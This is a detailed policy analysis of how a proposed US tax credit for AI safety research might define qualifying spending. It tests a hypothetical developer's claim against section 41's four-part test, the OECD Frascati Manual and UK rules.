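# Defining Qualifying Expenditure for an AI Safety Research Tax Credit

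## How a research tax credit works and what has been proposed for AI safety

A research tax credit reduces the tax a company owes if the company spends money on research. The usual argument for it is that research benefits people other than the company that pays for it, so companies do too little of it on their own. The United States has had such a credit since 1981, and many other countries have their own.

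In 2025 an advocacy group and two law professors each proposed an additional tax credit for research that makes artificial intelligence (AI) safer. Such a credit needs a legal definition of qualifying expenditure, the spending a company may count when it calculates its credit. The definition is harder to write for AI safety than for research in general, because the same engineers, computers and experiments often make an AI system both safer and more capable.

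### Credits, deductions and exemptions

A company with $1 billion of taxable income owes $210 million at the US corporate rate of 21 percent. A $10 million credit reduces that bill to $200 million. A $10 million deduction reduces the company's taxable income instead, so it saves 21 percent of that amount, or $2.1 million. An exemption for $10 million of income also saves $2.1 million, but a company normally has to spend money on its business to get a deduction, and it need not spend anything to get an exemption.

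US companies deduct the cost of domestic research in the year they incur it, and they can claim the research credit as well. A company that claims the credit must either reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit or take a credit reduced by 21%, the corporate tax rate, so a $10 million credit is worth about $7.9 million.

### How the US research credit rewards spending above a base

Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Credit for increasing research activities*, sets the regular credit at 20 percent of the amount by which a company's qualified research expenses exceed a base. The base roughly approximates what the company would have spent on research anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), it is a fixed percentage of the company's average yearly sales over the previous four years. For older companies,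 that percentage reflects their ratio of research spending to sales between 1984 and 1988. The base cannot be less than half of the current year's qualified expenses, and nearly all companies hit that floor. A company at the floor with $200 million of qualified expenses gets 20 percent of $100 million, which is $20 million, or 10 percent of what it spent.

Companies may choose a simpler version, which accounts for the larger share of claims by value. The credit is 14 percent of research spending above a base, which is half of the company's average research spending over the previous three years. A company that spends a steady $200 million has a base of $100 million and a credit of $14 million. If it spends one dollar more this year, it earns another 14 cents, but the extra dollar also raises the base in each of the next three years, reducing the credit by a little over 2 cents each time.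 After discounting for the delay, about 8 of the 14 cents remain. The Congressional Research Service puts the average effective rate across both versions at 8.2 percent and concludes that the base rules target new research no better than a flat credit would.

Qualifying expenses include researchers' wages, materials and part of what a company pays contractors, but generally not equipment or buildings. A large company can use the credit to offset only about three quarters of its income tax in a year. It can carry any unused credit back one year or forward up to twenty. A company with losses owes no income tax, so it has to wait to use the credit unless the law makes it refundable, meaning the government pays it in cash.

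### The kinds of work in question

Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Interpretability is research into how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. Developing better interpretability techniques does not require access to the largest models, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out, so universities as well as companies can do this work.

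An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can help a novice make a weapon. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Model security protects a system from theft and tampering. It mainly protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Capabilities work, by contrast, is research meant to make an AI system able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply.

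### The pledge behind both proposals

Both papers rely on the same episode. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team that would work on severe risks from AI. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team and its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent.

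The episode is decent evidence that a company with plenty of money may still give its safety researchers too few resources. It also shows why definitions need care. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's "compute budget", while Arbel quotes it as 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date", which is a different promise. Under Arbel's wording, a company that doubled its computing capacity after making the pledge could keep it with 10 percent of the new total.

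### The proposal of Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from March 2025, proposes a 25 percent credit on qualifying investments in eight fields: AI governance, security, safety, alignment, transparency, data privacy, bias and fairness, and human-AI collaboration. Each field is explained in one phrase, such as "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values" for alignment. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would write the remaining definitions and could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies.

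A company would have to spend more on these fields than it did the year before and publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them. It would also have to maintain a public safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses risks, secures its systems and responds to incidents. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's longer explanation for the same group, proposes that the framework also include if-then commitments, which state what a developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It would also limit the credit to developers of frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. The memo proposes that the credit lapse after ten years, to force a review.

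Haykel's worked example describes the credit as an income exemption, an error that would matter if copied into a draft. In the example, a fictional developer called Matrix has $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying investments. Haykel takes 25 percent of the investments, or $10 million, and calls it the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. But exempting $10 million of income at a 21 percent tax rate saves Matrix only $2.1 million, whereas a $10 million credit saves it $10 million. The exemption would be worth 5.25 percent of what Matrix spent, which is less than the average company already gets from the ordinary research credit. Since the memo and Haykel both propose a "25% tax credit", the $10 million saving is almost certainly the intended one.

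The rule about the previous year's spending is also ambiguous, and more money is at stake. Under section 41, a company subtracts a base amount from its spending and earns credit on the excess. Matrix earns its 25 percent on the whole $40 million, so the previous year's figure seems to be a threshold above which a company gets credit on all its spending. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, it would receive $10 million under a threshold, but only $250,000 (25 percent of $1 million) if the previous year's spending were subtracted. Haykel defends the rule as a way to reward new investment "rather than subsidizing existing investments", and only subtraction does that. A threshold also makes the first dollar above $39 million worth about $9.75 million to Matrix, which gives it a strong reason to shift spending from one year to the next.

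For companies that make losses, Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradable. The memo describes the credit as a complement to existing research incentives, but does not settle whether a company may claim both for the same spending, or whether it must reduce its deductions as it does for the research credit.

Axios reported in March 2025 that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package. The package became law without the credit, though it restored the immediate deduction of research costs. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service still counted four credits in section 41: the regular credit, the simplified credit, a credit for basic research at universities, and a credit for energy research. The energy credit is at least a precedent for singling out one field of research.

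Neither proposal appears to have become a bill. The AI-related tax credits in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* are for staff training. The AI Workforce Training Act would give employers a credit for 30 percent of the cost of AI courses, up to $2,500 per employee. The American Leadership in AI Act includes a 50 percent credit for training employees in cybersecurity. It would also have NIST standardize red-teaming, but the credit covers only the training.

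### The proposal of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel

Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, propose a safety research credit as part of a larger scheme. Their draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), combined it with tax credits for people who buy safe AI products, escalating tax penalties for developers that do not comply, and public safety research financed from the penalties. *Racing to Safety*, the version published in the SMU Law Review in 2026, keeps the research credit and the consumer incentives but drops the penalties as a separate mechanism. It would fund public safety work by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. This fits the article's argument that fear of losing a race with China has put most ordinary regulation out of reach, and that tax incentives can "make safety research profitable without making capability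 research unprofitable".

The proposed AI safety credit is modeled on the one Congress created in 1983 for orphan drugs, medicines for diseases too rare to attract investment. Arbel argues that drug companies already had money and that the credit changed where they invested additional money, which is also the purpose of a safety credit. The comparison is weaker when it comes to defining which spending qualifies. OMB's *Tax credit for orphan drug research* describes the orphan drug credit as 25 percent of the cost of clinical tests that the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs against rare diseases. Because the agency has already decided which tests a drug needs, tax officials can look up most of what qualifies, but no US agency has done the same for AI safety.

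Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept this. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, they would start with broad but verifiable categories of safety spending and refine them as the field matures, because waiting for perfect measures would only favor capabilities work in the meantime. The draft's categories include alignment research, interpretability, tests of how well a system withstands deliberate attack, and training for staff in secure AI design. An inspector can verify that a company paid an alignment team's salaries, but it is harder to verify that the team spent the year on alignment. Broad initial categories would leave much of that to the company's own description.

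Arbel calls this difficulty the most serious objection to subsidies for safety research and gives two answers. The first is that the companion article includes attestation and audit. The second is that a company would be irrational to build elaborate schemes for diverting a modest subsidy into capabilities work, because it already has strong reasons to fund that work and would risk its reputation. The second answer is persuasive about diversion, but a company could instead relabel work it already planned as safety research, at little cost beyond the paperwork. A baseline like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would not stop this in the first year, because newly relabeled spending would look the same as an increase in safety research.

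### The example claim

To see how much money depends on the definition, suppose a fictional frontier developer claims a safety credit on $200 million of spending in one year.

| Line | Spending | Amount | Credit at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wages of interpretability researchers | $20 million | $5 million |
| B | Preference training that makes a model both more helpful and more likely to refuse harmful requests | $30 million | $7.5 million |
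| C | Evaluations and red-teaming | $25 million | $6.25 million |
| D | Security of model weights | $15 million | $3.75 million |
| E | Rented computing for safety experiments | $80 million | $20 million |
| F | Payments to outsiders | $20 million | $5 million |
| G | Studies of bias and social impact | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| | Total | $200 million | $50 million |

Preference training, in line B, means training a model on judgments about which of two answers is better. The judges may reward useful answers and safe refusals in the same session, so the company cannot easily separate its spending on usefulness from its spending on safety. The outsiders in line F are evaluation firms, nonprofits and universities.

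For simplicity, the example assumes a flat 25 percent credit on all qualifying spending, with no base amount to subtract and no precondition for claiming. It also assumes that the company owes enough tax to use the whole credit, and it ignores the ordinary research credit and any adjustment to deductions. Each $10 million that qualifies therefore saves the company $2.5 million in tax and costs the Treasury the same amount. The credit would be $50 million if every line qualified and $5 million if only the interpretability wages did. The largest item is the computing in line E, at 40 percent of the claim.

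## Putting AI safety work through the US four-part test

A safety credit must first define research, and section 41 already has a definition that companies and tax officials know well. Congress could borrow it by limiting the credit to "qualified research" on AI safety. On lines A (interpretability wages) and D (security of model weights) of the example claim, this would disqualify $16 million of the $35 million.

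Under section 41, research has to meet four conditions, which the IRS, in its *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), calls the four-part test:

1. The spending counts as domestic research or experimental expenditure under section 174A, the provision that lets companies deduct research costs immediately.
2. The company does the work to discover information that is technological in nature.
3. The company intends to use that information in a new or improved business component. This means a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that the company sells, leases, licenses or uses in its own business.
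4. Substantially all of the work forms part of a process of experimentation, which has to relate to a new or improved function, performance, reliability or quality.

The company must meet all four conditions separately for each business component.

Two hypothetical projects show how the four tests apply. In an interpretability project, researchers build a deception monitor, a tool that reads a commercial model's internal activity and warns when the model is about to produce a false statement. They do not know which internal signals to use, so they compare several methods. In a security project, engineers build a transfer limiter, which restricts how fast data can leave the servers that hold the model's weights, so that an intruder would need months to copy them. The engineers do not know how to limit transfers without slowing the service for paying customers.

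### Research spending and the 2025 amendment

Section 174A, *Domestic research or experimental expenditures*, covers what a company pays for domestic research in connection with its business. The IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) explains that these costs are for activities meant to eliminate uncertainty about developing or improving a product. Uncertainty exists if the information available to the company does not establish whether it can make the product, what method to use, or what the design should be. The monitor's researchers are uncertain about the method and the limiter's engineers about the design, so both projects pass. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025), notes that section 174A also treats the cost of developing any software as research expenditure. Safety work that consists of writing software should therefore have little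 trouble qualifying for the deduction, though it still has to meet the other conditions.

Congress changed the link between the two sections in 2025. Section 41 previously required only that a company's research costs "may be treated" as research expenditure. It now requires that they "are treated" that way, which according to Morgan Lewis apparently means the company must have accounted for them as research. A company can do this on its original return, but may be unable to when amending an old one, because it generally cannot change its accounting method on an amended return.

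The change could matter for line D. A company may well record its security department as an ordinary running cost and realize only later that some of the engineers were doing research. If the safety credit used the older phrase, the company could still claim for them. The Treasury regulation on the four-part test, *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* (eCFR), still had the older phrase in August 2026, so a drafter who copies the definition from the regulation instead of the statute gets a different rule.

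### Technological information

Information is technological in nature if the experiments that produce it rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. Both projects rely on computer science. The regulation does not require the company to discover anything new to its field, or to succeed. A patent is conclusive evidence that the company has discovered technological information, but the company does not need one.

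This low bar suits safety work better than research in general. A company that catches up with its rivals produces little knowledge that others can use, which weakens the case for subsidizing its research. But if a second developer works out for itself how to protect its model weights, the public is safer even though the work adds nothing to the field's knowledge.

Section 41 excludes the reproduction of an existing business component from plans, specifications or public information, so a developer gets no credit for rebuilding an interpretability tool exactly as published. If the tool fails on the developer's much larger model and researchers have to experiment to make it work, their experiments can qualify.

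### A product or process to improve

The deception monitor and the limiter do not have to be for sale. The company can treat each one as an improvement to its chatbot or as software that it uses in its own business.

Research that serves no product is harder to fit into the test. The IRS warns its examiners that companies often put all their research into one broad category, when they must tie the research they claim to a particular business component. "AI safety" is too broad to count as a business component.

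Suppose $14 million of the wages in line A went to researchers who studied the company's commercial models to improve the next versions. The other $6 million went to researchers who trained small models purely to learn how neural networks represent ideas. They published their findings and had no application in mind. The $14 million qualifies and earns a credit of $3.5 million. The $6 million does not qualify because that research has no business component, so the company loses $1.5 million of credit.

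The company might reply that a general method of interpreting models is itself a "technique" that it uses in its business. This is a reasonable argument because section 41 requires only that the company intend the information to be useful in a new or improved component. The argument would be much stronger if the project plan included a use for the method in the company's products. But the same experiments would then qualify or fail depending on how the plan was worded, and companies would quickly learn to word their plans to qualify.

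This result also favors the wrong work for a safety credit, because other developers and universities can probably make more use of general findings about small models than of a monitor built for one company's chatbot. Section 41 has a separate credit for basic research, defined as original investigation to advance scientific knowledge without a specific commercial objective. The $6 million of work fits that definition, but the credit covers only cash that a company pays to universities and certain other organizations, not the wages of its own staff.

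A drafter could fix this by letting in-house safety research qualify if it meets either the business-component condition or the definition of basic research. The company would recover its $1.5 million. Inspectors could no longer count on having a named product to check a claim against, so the statute would have to require a substitute, such as a written research question dated before the work began.

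### Experimentation and the 80 percent rule

To meet the regulation's definition of a process of experimentation, a company must identify an uncertainty, identify one or more alternatives that might resolve it, and evaluate those alternatives, for instance by modeling, simulation or systematic trial and error. Two of the regulation's examples concern software that spreads users' requests across several servers. In one, the company decides without testing to send requests to each server in turn, and its work does not qualify. In the other, the company finds that existing algorithms cannot handle its traffic, so it designs and tests several new ones, and its work qualifies. The transfer limiter qualifies if its engineers work like the second company.

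"Substantially all" means at least 80 percent of the research activities on a business component, measured by cost or on another reasonable basis that the company applies consistently. If experimentation reaches 80 percent, the remaining activities also count, as long as their costs are research spending and no exclusion applies. In the regulation's example, a carmaker redesigns a hood to save fuel. Modeling and testing alternative designs make up 85 percent of the work, so the other 15 percent also qualifies.

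Suppose the deception monitor costs $5 million. If $4.2 million of that goes to experiments, the share is 84 percent and the whole $5 million qualifies. If only $3.9 million does, the share is 78 percent and the monitor as a whole fails. The company then has to rely on the shrinking-back rule, under which the test is applied again to a smaller part of the product. A $300,000 difference in how the company classifies its own costs can put the full $5 million in doubt.

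If at least 80 percent of an employee's work is qualified research, or direct supervision or support of it, the company can count all of that employee's wages. It cannot use this rounding to reach the separate 80 percent threshold for experiments. For a researcher who spends 85 percent of the year on experiments, the company can count all of the wages but only 85 percent of the work toward that threshold.

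Most of line D fails at this point. Suppose $10 million of it paid for commercial security products and the staff who chose and installed them. In the regulation's examples, a retailer that compares vendors' warehouse software is not experimenting, and neither is a manufacturer that mostly chooses among the standard settings of a purchased system. The $10 million therefore does not qualify, and the company loses $2.5 million of credit. It could still claim for custom software that it had to develop by experiment to make a purchased product work with its own systems.

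Disqualifying purchases of commercial security products makes sense in a research credit, but a proven product may protect model weights better than an experimental one. If Congress wants to reward security itself, it has to exempt security spending from the research requirement.

### Why the test cannot identify safety

Section 41 accepts a range of purposes broad enough to cover a great deal of safety work. A monitor that catches false statements makes a chatbot more reliable. Training that makes a model harder to trick into giving dangerous instructions improves its quality, at least by the standards of the company that sells it. The only purposes the statute rules out are those related to style, taste, or cosmetic or seasonal factors. This might exclude work on the tone of a chatbot's refusals, but not work on which requests it refuses.

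The test's terms describe capabilities work at least as well as they describe safety work. A model that writes better code has an improved function, and one that answers faster has improved performance. If the researchers behind the deception monitor used their findings to make the model better at mathematics instead, the company could pass all four parts with much the same evidence. A 25 percent credit for any AI research that passes the test would mostly subsidize capabilities work. The statute can use the four-part test to confirm that a company did research, but it needs a separate rule to limit the credit to safety research.

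### Exclusions that affect AI developers

Some work does not qualify even though it meets all four conditions. Routine testing for quality control is excluded, for example, and this exclusion matters mainly for the evaluations in line C.

Research on a business component stops qualifying once commercial production begins. Under the regulation, production begins when the component is ready for sale or use, or meets the company's basic requirements for it. The regulation also treats debugging as work done after production begins. This fits AI poorly, because developers keep changing a model's safeguards after release as users find ways around them, and an examiner could call each change debugging. The IRS notes that the list of excluded activities includes "debugging" but not "correction of flaws", but it does not explain how an examiner should tell them apart.

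Research toward a new or improved product counts as a new project, so a developer can keep claiming for work on its next model. The same work may qualify if the company assigns it to the next model but not if it assigns it to the current one. A drafter could adapt the regulation's exception for medicines, which lets a drug company claim for clinical tests of an approved drug if the tests are meant to establish a new use that the Food and Drug Administration must approve. A similar exception could cover research into unexpected behavior in released models. No agency approves such research, so the statute would have to set the limit itself, perhaps by requiring that the behavior was unknown at release.

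Foreign research does not qualify either, even if Americans carry it out. A company with interpretability teams in San Francisco and London can generally claim only for the work done in San Francisco. The example claim assumes that all the work was done in the United States. A safer model is just as useful to the American public if part of the research happened in London, so keeping this exclusion needs another justification, such as domestic jobs.

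The exclusion for the social sciences also covers economics and the behavioral sciences. The IRS applies it according to the research process, regardless of what the result is for. A new formula for artists' paint can qualify, but research into Van Gogh's life cannot. Examining a model's internal activity to find out why it flatters users is computer science, but running psychological experiments on how the flattery affects them is behavioral science, so the company cannot claim for those experiments.

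A company also cannot claim the credit for research to the extent that someone else pays for it. In a June 2026 case, the Tax Court left an architecture firm to prove, project by project, that its research expenses exceeded what its clients had paid, according to KPMG (2026). An AI developer with a government contract for safety research would face the same burden of proof. The court also upheld the Treasury's regulation on funded research, despite a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. This is mildly reassuring for the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which leaves most definitions to the Treasury and the IRS. But the funded-research regulation is long-standing, and a new regulation defining AI safety would lack that history.

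### Safety tools as internal-use software

Section 41 generally excludes software that a company develops mainly for its own use. The regulation applies this exclusion to software for "general and administrative functions", meaning financial management, human resources and support services. Support services include "government compliance services" and "security services", which might seem to cover both the monitor and the limiter.

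The regulation's examples of security services are video surveillance and the protection of physical assets from fire and theft. The transfer limiter also prevents theft, but unlike a security camera, it protects data and is part of the system that delivers the product to customers. This distinction is open to argument because the list of support services is not exhaustive and includes data processing. None of the regulation's eighteen examples of internal-use software concerns data protection. Software that records which employees enter the server room would be much easier to exclude.

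Government compliance services would include a program that assembles reports for a regulator. The deception monitor instead examines how the product behaves, whether or not a law requires the developer to have one. However, the classification depends on the company's intent when development began. A project proposal that justified the monitor mainly as a way to comply with a safety law would help show that the work concerned safety, but it would also help an inspector who wanted to treat the monitor as compliance software. The phrase "risk management" also needs care, because AI developers use it for the dangers their models pose, while the regulation lists it as a financial management function.

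A company has two further arguments that the monitor need not meet the extra conditions for internal-use software. First, the IRS does not class software as internal-use if a company uses it internally but outside any general or administrative function, and the form for claiming the research credit has a category for such software. Second, software for use in qualified research is exempt from the extra conditions. The limiter might qualify for another exemption, for hardware and software that a company develops together as a single product and uses directly in providing its services.

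If neither the definition nor an exemption saved it, a safety tool would have to pass the "high threshold of innovation" test as well as the ordinary four parts. The company would have to show three things:

- The software would bring a substantial and economically significant improvement, such as lower cost or higher speed, if the development succeeded.
- The company committed substantial resources and, because of technical risk, was substantially uncertain of recovering them within a reasonable period.
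- The company could not buy or license software that would do the job without modifications that were themselves innovative and risky.

The condition about recovering resources is hard to apply to safety tools. A transfer limiter recovers its cost by preventing a theft that might never have happened, whereas a payroll program does so by saving hours of work. The condition can also be strict. In the regulation's example, a company linking an old business system to a new one does not know the right design and has no commercial product to buy, but it fails because it expects to find a design and recover its money in reasonable time.

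When software serves both administrative purposes and outside users, a company first separates out any part that serves only the outside users, which does not have to pass the extra test. For the rest, the company can count 25 percent of the otherwise qualifying expenses if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of the use. If an inspector put the whole transfer limiter in this 25 percent group, and the limiter made up the remaining $5 million of line D, only $1.25 million of that spending would count and the credit on it would fall from $1.25 million to $312,500.

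The better reading is that the limiter is not internal-use software, so the full $5 million counts in the example claim. A drafter can remove the doubt by adding one sentence saying that software for developing, testing or protecting an AI model does not count as internal-use software for the safety credit.

### What courts accept as proof

A company that meets every condition can still lose its credit if it cannot prove that it met them. *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Greaves, 2024) is a warning of this risk. The engineering firm designed heating, electrical and plumbing systems for hospitals and laboratories, and claimed credits for more than 200 projects. The firm and the IRS agreed that the court would try three of them as a sample. None of the three qualified, and the firm had to pay penalties.

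Phoenix argued that its six-stage design process resembled the scientific method, but Greaves looked for evidence of what its engineers had done. The firm had to identify the information it lacked at the start, show that this left the design uncertain, and show how its engineers investigated and tested alternatives. Calculations from data they already had and choices based on experience were not enough. Uncertainty about one part, such as the air vents in an operating room, did not make the design of the whole system uncertain.

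The firm's time sheets hurt its case most when it tried to fall back on smaller parts of its projects. Engineers had recorded their hours under descriptions such as "design", "HVAC" and "mark-ups", so the court could not connect the hours to particular problems. The work on one steam pipe was close to a real experiment. Engineers modeled the stress on the pipe, changed the design and reran the model until it showed no ruptures. A partner testified that only three people had worked on the pipe, but the time sheets showed a fourth, and the court could not tell who else had.

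If an interpretability researcher recorded a year's work as "interpretability", the company would be in much the same position as Phoenix. AI developers do have an advantage, because their computers can log each experiment's settings and results as it runs. A company could use those logs to show that its researchers compared alternatives. It would still need a record of what they were uncertain about and which product they were trying to improve.

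Two earlier claims failed for similar lack of proof. In *Siemer Milling* (2019), the Tax Court rejected a flour company's claim because its records did not show that it had carried out a process of experimentation. In *Little Sandy Coal*, a company claimed credits for designing and building 11 vessels, each the first of its kind. Greaves cites the Tax Court's opinion for the rule that the company must supply enough information to calculate both the numerator of the 80 percent fraction (the experiments) and the denominator (all research activities that no exclusion covers). A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, the judges disagreed with parts of the Tax Court's reasoning but concluded that the company had "claimed more tax credit than it could prove". The firm considers their approach to the 80 percent rule more favorable to taxpayers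 than the Tax Court's.

The most recent of these experimentation cases shows that a claim can succeed in part. In *George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Greaves (2026) considered seven trials by a chicken producer that already collected large amounts of data on its flocks. The main dispute was whether the producer had run experiments at the time or relabeled routine data collection afterward. Greaves asked which came first, "the research or the research credit study". The court accepted some of the trials, including work on feed additives, vaccines and genetic lines. Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Court Upholds Some Research Expenses for Chicken Producer* (2026) puts the qualifying expenses at about $14.3 million over three years. Grant Thornton's *Tax Court memo reinforces importance of high-quality documentation* attributes the failure of the other trials mainly to poor documentation.

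AI developers also collect data in the ordinary course of business, including records of how people use their models and where the safeguards fail. A company that searched those records for studies to claim after Congress enacted a safety credit would invite the same dispute. KPMG (2026) reports that the court also refused to accept estimates of the producer's research spending in the base years without a sufficient factual basis, which lowered the producer's credit. This ruling matters if the safety credit rewards only increases in spending, because few developers are likely to have separate records of their safety spending from before the credit existed. The statute would have to specify what evidence of earlier spending is sufficient, or start counting from its first year.

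Tax returns will soon supply some of the missing detail, though probably not for safety work. For tax years that begin after 2025, the IRS requires many companies to break down their research expenses by business component. A company lists its components from largest to smallest until they account for 80 percent of its research expenses or it has listed 50, and reports the rest as a single total. If a developer spends billions of dollars on new models, that total could easily include a $5 million deception monitor, so the safety credit would need its own form.

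## Using the OECD's definition of research instead

Section 41 excludes $6 million of the interpretability wages in line A because that research serves no product. Many other countries start from a definition that doesn't require research to serve a product. It comes from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to collecting statistics on research and development (R&D). The manual is published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

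Statisticians from those countries agreed on the first version in Frascati, Italy, in 1963 so that governments could compare their research spending. The seventh edition, from 2015, was still current in late November 2026. The OECD has supplemented it with guidance such as *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*, which covers machine learning projects.

The manual has never been binding, and the OECD says it was not originally intended for use in legislation. Many countries' laws refer to it anyway, and some tax rules copy its definition with changes. A statute that relies on the manual should name the edition. Otherwise a new edition could change who gets the credit without a vote in Congress.

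### Five criteria and three cases

The manual's second chapter, the OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), defines R&D as creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge and find new applications for it. Such work has to meet five criteria, which the table applies to three hypothetical projects:

- Researchers look for a new interpretability method that detects deception.
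- Researchers repeat another developer's published experiment, which found that a certain kind of training stops models from deceiving users.
- Staff write a policy on what the company will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

| Criterion | New interpretability method | Replication | Policy document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel: aims at findings new to the business and not already in use in its industry | Yes, if rivals do not already use it | Only if it does more than copy | Usually no |
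| Creative: pursues original concepts or hypotheses | Yes | Yes, if it tests the claim in a new way | Usually no |
| Uncertain: the outcome, cost or time is unclear at the start | Yes | Yes, the result may not hold | Barely, since the company knows it can write one |
| Systematic: has a plan, a budget and records | Yes, with records | Yes, with records | Possibly |
| Transferable or reproducible: others can use or repeat the results | Yes, if the researchers write it up | Yes, if the researchers write it up | Others can read it, but it contains few findings |

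The replication is the hardest to classify. The manual excludes copying, imitation and reverse engineering, but it accepts that a project to reproduce a result can be novel if it finds possible discrepancies. On a literal reading, the company would get a credit if the published result failed to replicate and nothing if it held up. That fits badly with the rest of the manual, which counts research with negative results and generally classifies projects by their aims.

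It would also be a poor rule for safety, because a developer that relies on a published safeguard needs to know whether it works. A statute could instead let a replication qualify if the company recorded beforehand why the original result might not hold, for instance because the original paper tested only small models.

The policy document more clearly falls outside the definition. The manual excludes policy advice, legal advice and other close support for policy decisions, whether the policies are a government's or a company's own. Research that informs a policy can still qualify. If the company ran original experiments to measure how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, it could claim for the experiments but not for drafting the threshold. "AI governance" is one of the eight fields in the memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, but much of the work that companies put under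 that name would not qualify under the OECD's definition.

The OECD considers human input inherent to creativity, so its creativity criterion requires a contribution from a researcher in every project. AI developers could easily overlook this condition. If AI agents designed and ran a company's interpretability experiments, the company would have to show what its researchers contributed. The OECD's manual sets no minimum contribution, so a drafter who expects such claims should set one or drop the condition.

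### Where the manual and section 41 disagree

| | Section 41 | Frascati Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a product | The research must aim at a new or improved business component | None |
| Social science | Does not qualify | Qualifies if it meets the five criteria |
| Basic research | In-house work needs a business component; a separate credit covers payments to universities and certain other organizations | Qualifies, including when a company does it in-house |
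| Transferable results | No such condition | Necessary, but the company may keep them secret |
| Problems found after release | Work after commercial production begins does not qualify | Work qualifies if the problem demands further research |

The $6 million that does not qualify under section 41 paid for basic research, which the manual defines as work done mainly to acquire new knowledge with no particular application in view. That money can therefore qualify along with the $14 million of research on commercial models, and the credit on line A rises from $3.5 million to the full $5 million. The company still has to show that each project met the five criteria. It could not count time researchers spent routinely running established tools on each new model.

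A company can show that its research concerns safety and still meet the "no particular application" condition, because the manual includes a category called oriented basic research, which has a general direction but no specific use in view. The manual's example is research into energy-saving technologies, and interpretability research meant to make future models safer fits equally well. Basic research meant to make models more capable also fits, so a statute using this definition depends even more on its separate rule for safety.

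The difference over social science affects line G, the $10 million of studies of bias and social impact, and the psychological experiments on flattery that section 41 excludes. Under the manual, original experiments can qualify, but applying established survey methods to another question is routine work and does not. If the statute treats the subjects on line G as safety, up to $2.5 million of credit depends on this distinction.

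The result for line D does not change. The manual counts creating original security techniques as research, but not using standard ones, so the $10 million of commercial security products still does not qualify.

### Research that stays secret

A company can meet the OECD's transferability criterion without sharing its results with outsiders. The criterion requires only that the results do not remain solely in the researchers' minds. The OECD expects businesses to protect their findings, by secrecy if they wish, and to record them for their other researchers. A developer that discovered a reliable way to detect deception could write it up on an internal server and claim the full credit, so the criterion does little to ensure that anyone outside the company benefits.

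Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether a result is reproducible. Outsiders cannot repeat an experiment without the model's weights, and the developer cannot repeat it after deleting the model. An inspector would have to accept the developer's report unless the statute required the developer to keep the code, the settings and the version of the model used.

The novelty criterion poses a related problem because it requires that findings not already be in use in the industry, and a developer cannot know what its rivals do in secret. If a rival had secretly used the same transfer limiter for a year, a literal reading would disqualify the $5 million that the company in the example spent developing its own.

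Some of this work should stay secret because a detailed description of the limiter could help an intruder defeat it. So a drafter can treat transferability as a rule about internal records and put any duty to publish in a separate provision.

### How the UK adapts the definition

UK tax law uses similar ideas. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issues guidelines on what counts as research, and parliamentary regulations give them legal force. According to *Frascati code*, a guide by the accounting firm Bishop Fleming, the main requirements come from the manual's criteria of novelty and uncertainty.

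Under DSIT's *CIRD81910* (2023), a project must seek an advance in science or technology by resolving a scientific or technological uncertainty. The advance must add to overall knowledge or capability in the field, not just the company's own. An uncertainty exists only if a competent professional working in the field could not readily find or deduce the answer.

The OECD's definition requires no aim beyond new knowledge, so all $20 million of line A could meet it too, although a particular tax relief may have narrower rules. The UK's relief excludes social science, as section 41 does. Since April 2023 it has accepted advances in pure mathematics, which helps researchers who try to prove theorems about how AI systems behave.

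The guidelines also solve the problem of the rival's secret limiter. They measure an advance against publicly available knowledge and what a professional could readily deduce from it, so a company can claim for work that duplicates a rival's trade secret. Copying a published technique does not count, even if the technique is new to the company.

This makes the UK test stricter than section 41 for ordinary development. The transfer limiter passes in the United States, but in the UK it would fail if a competent professional could readily work out a suitable design from public information. The company would then lose $1.25 million of credit on the limiter, which would cancel most of the $1.5 million it gained on line A. The $5 million still counts in the example claim because we assume no such information was available.

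The UK has no equivalent of the US 80 percent rule. It counts activities that directly contribute to resolving the uncertainty, plus some supporting work such as administration. If $3.9 million of the $5 million spent on the deception monitor went to experiments, the company could count that $3.9 million in the UK, whereas the monitor as a whole would fail the 80 percent rule under section 41.

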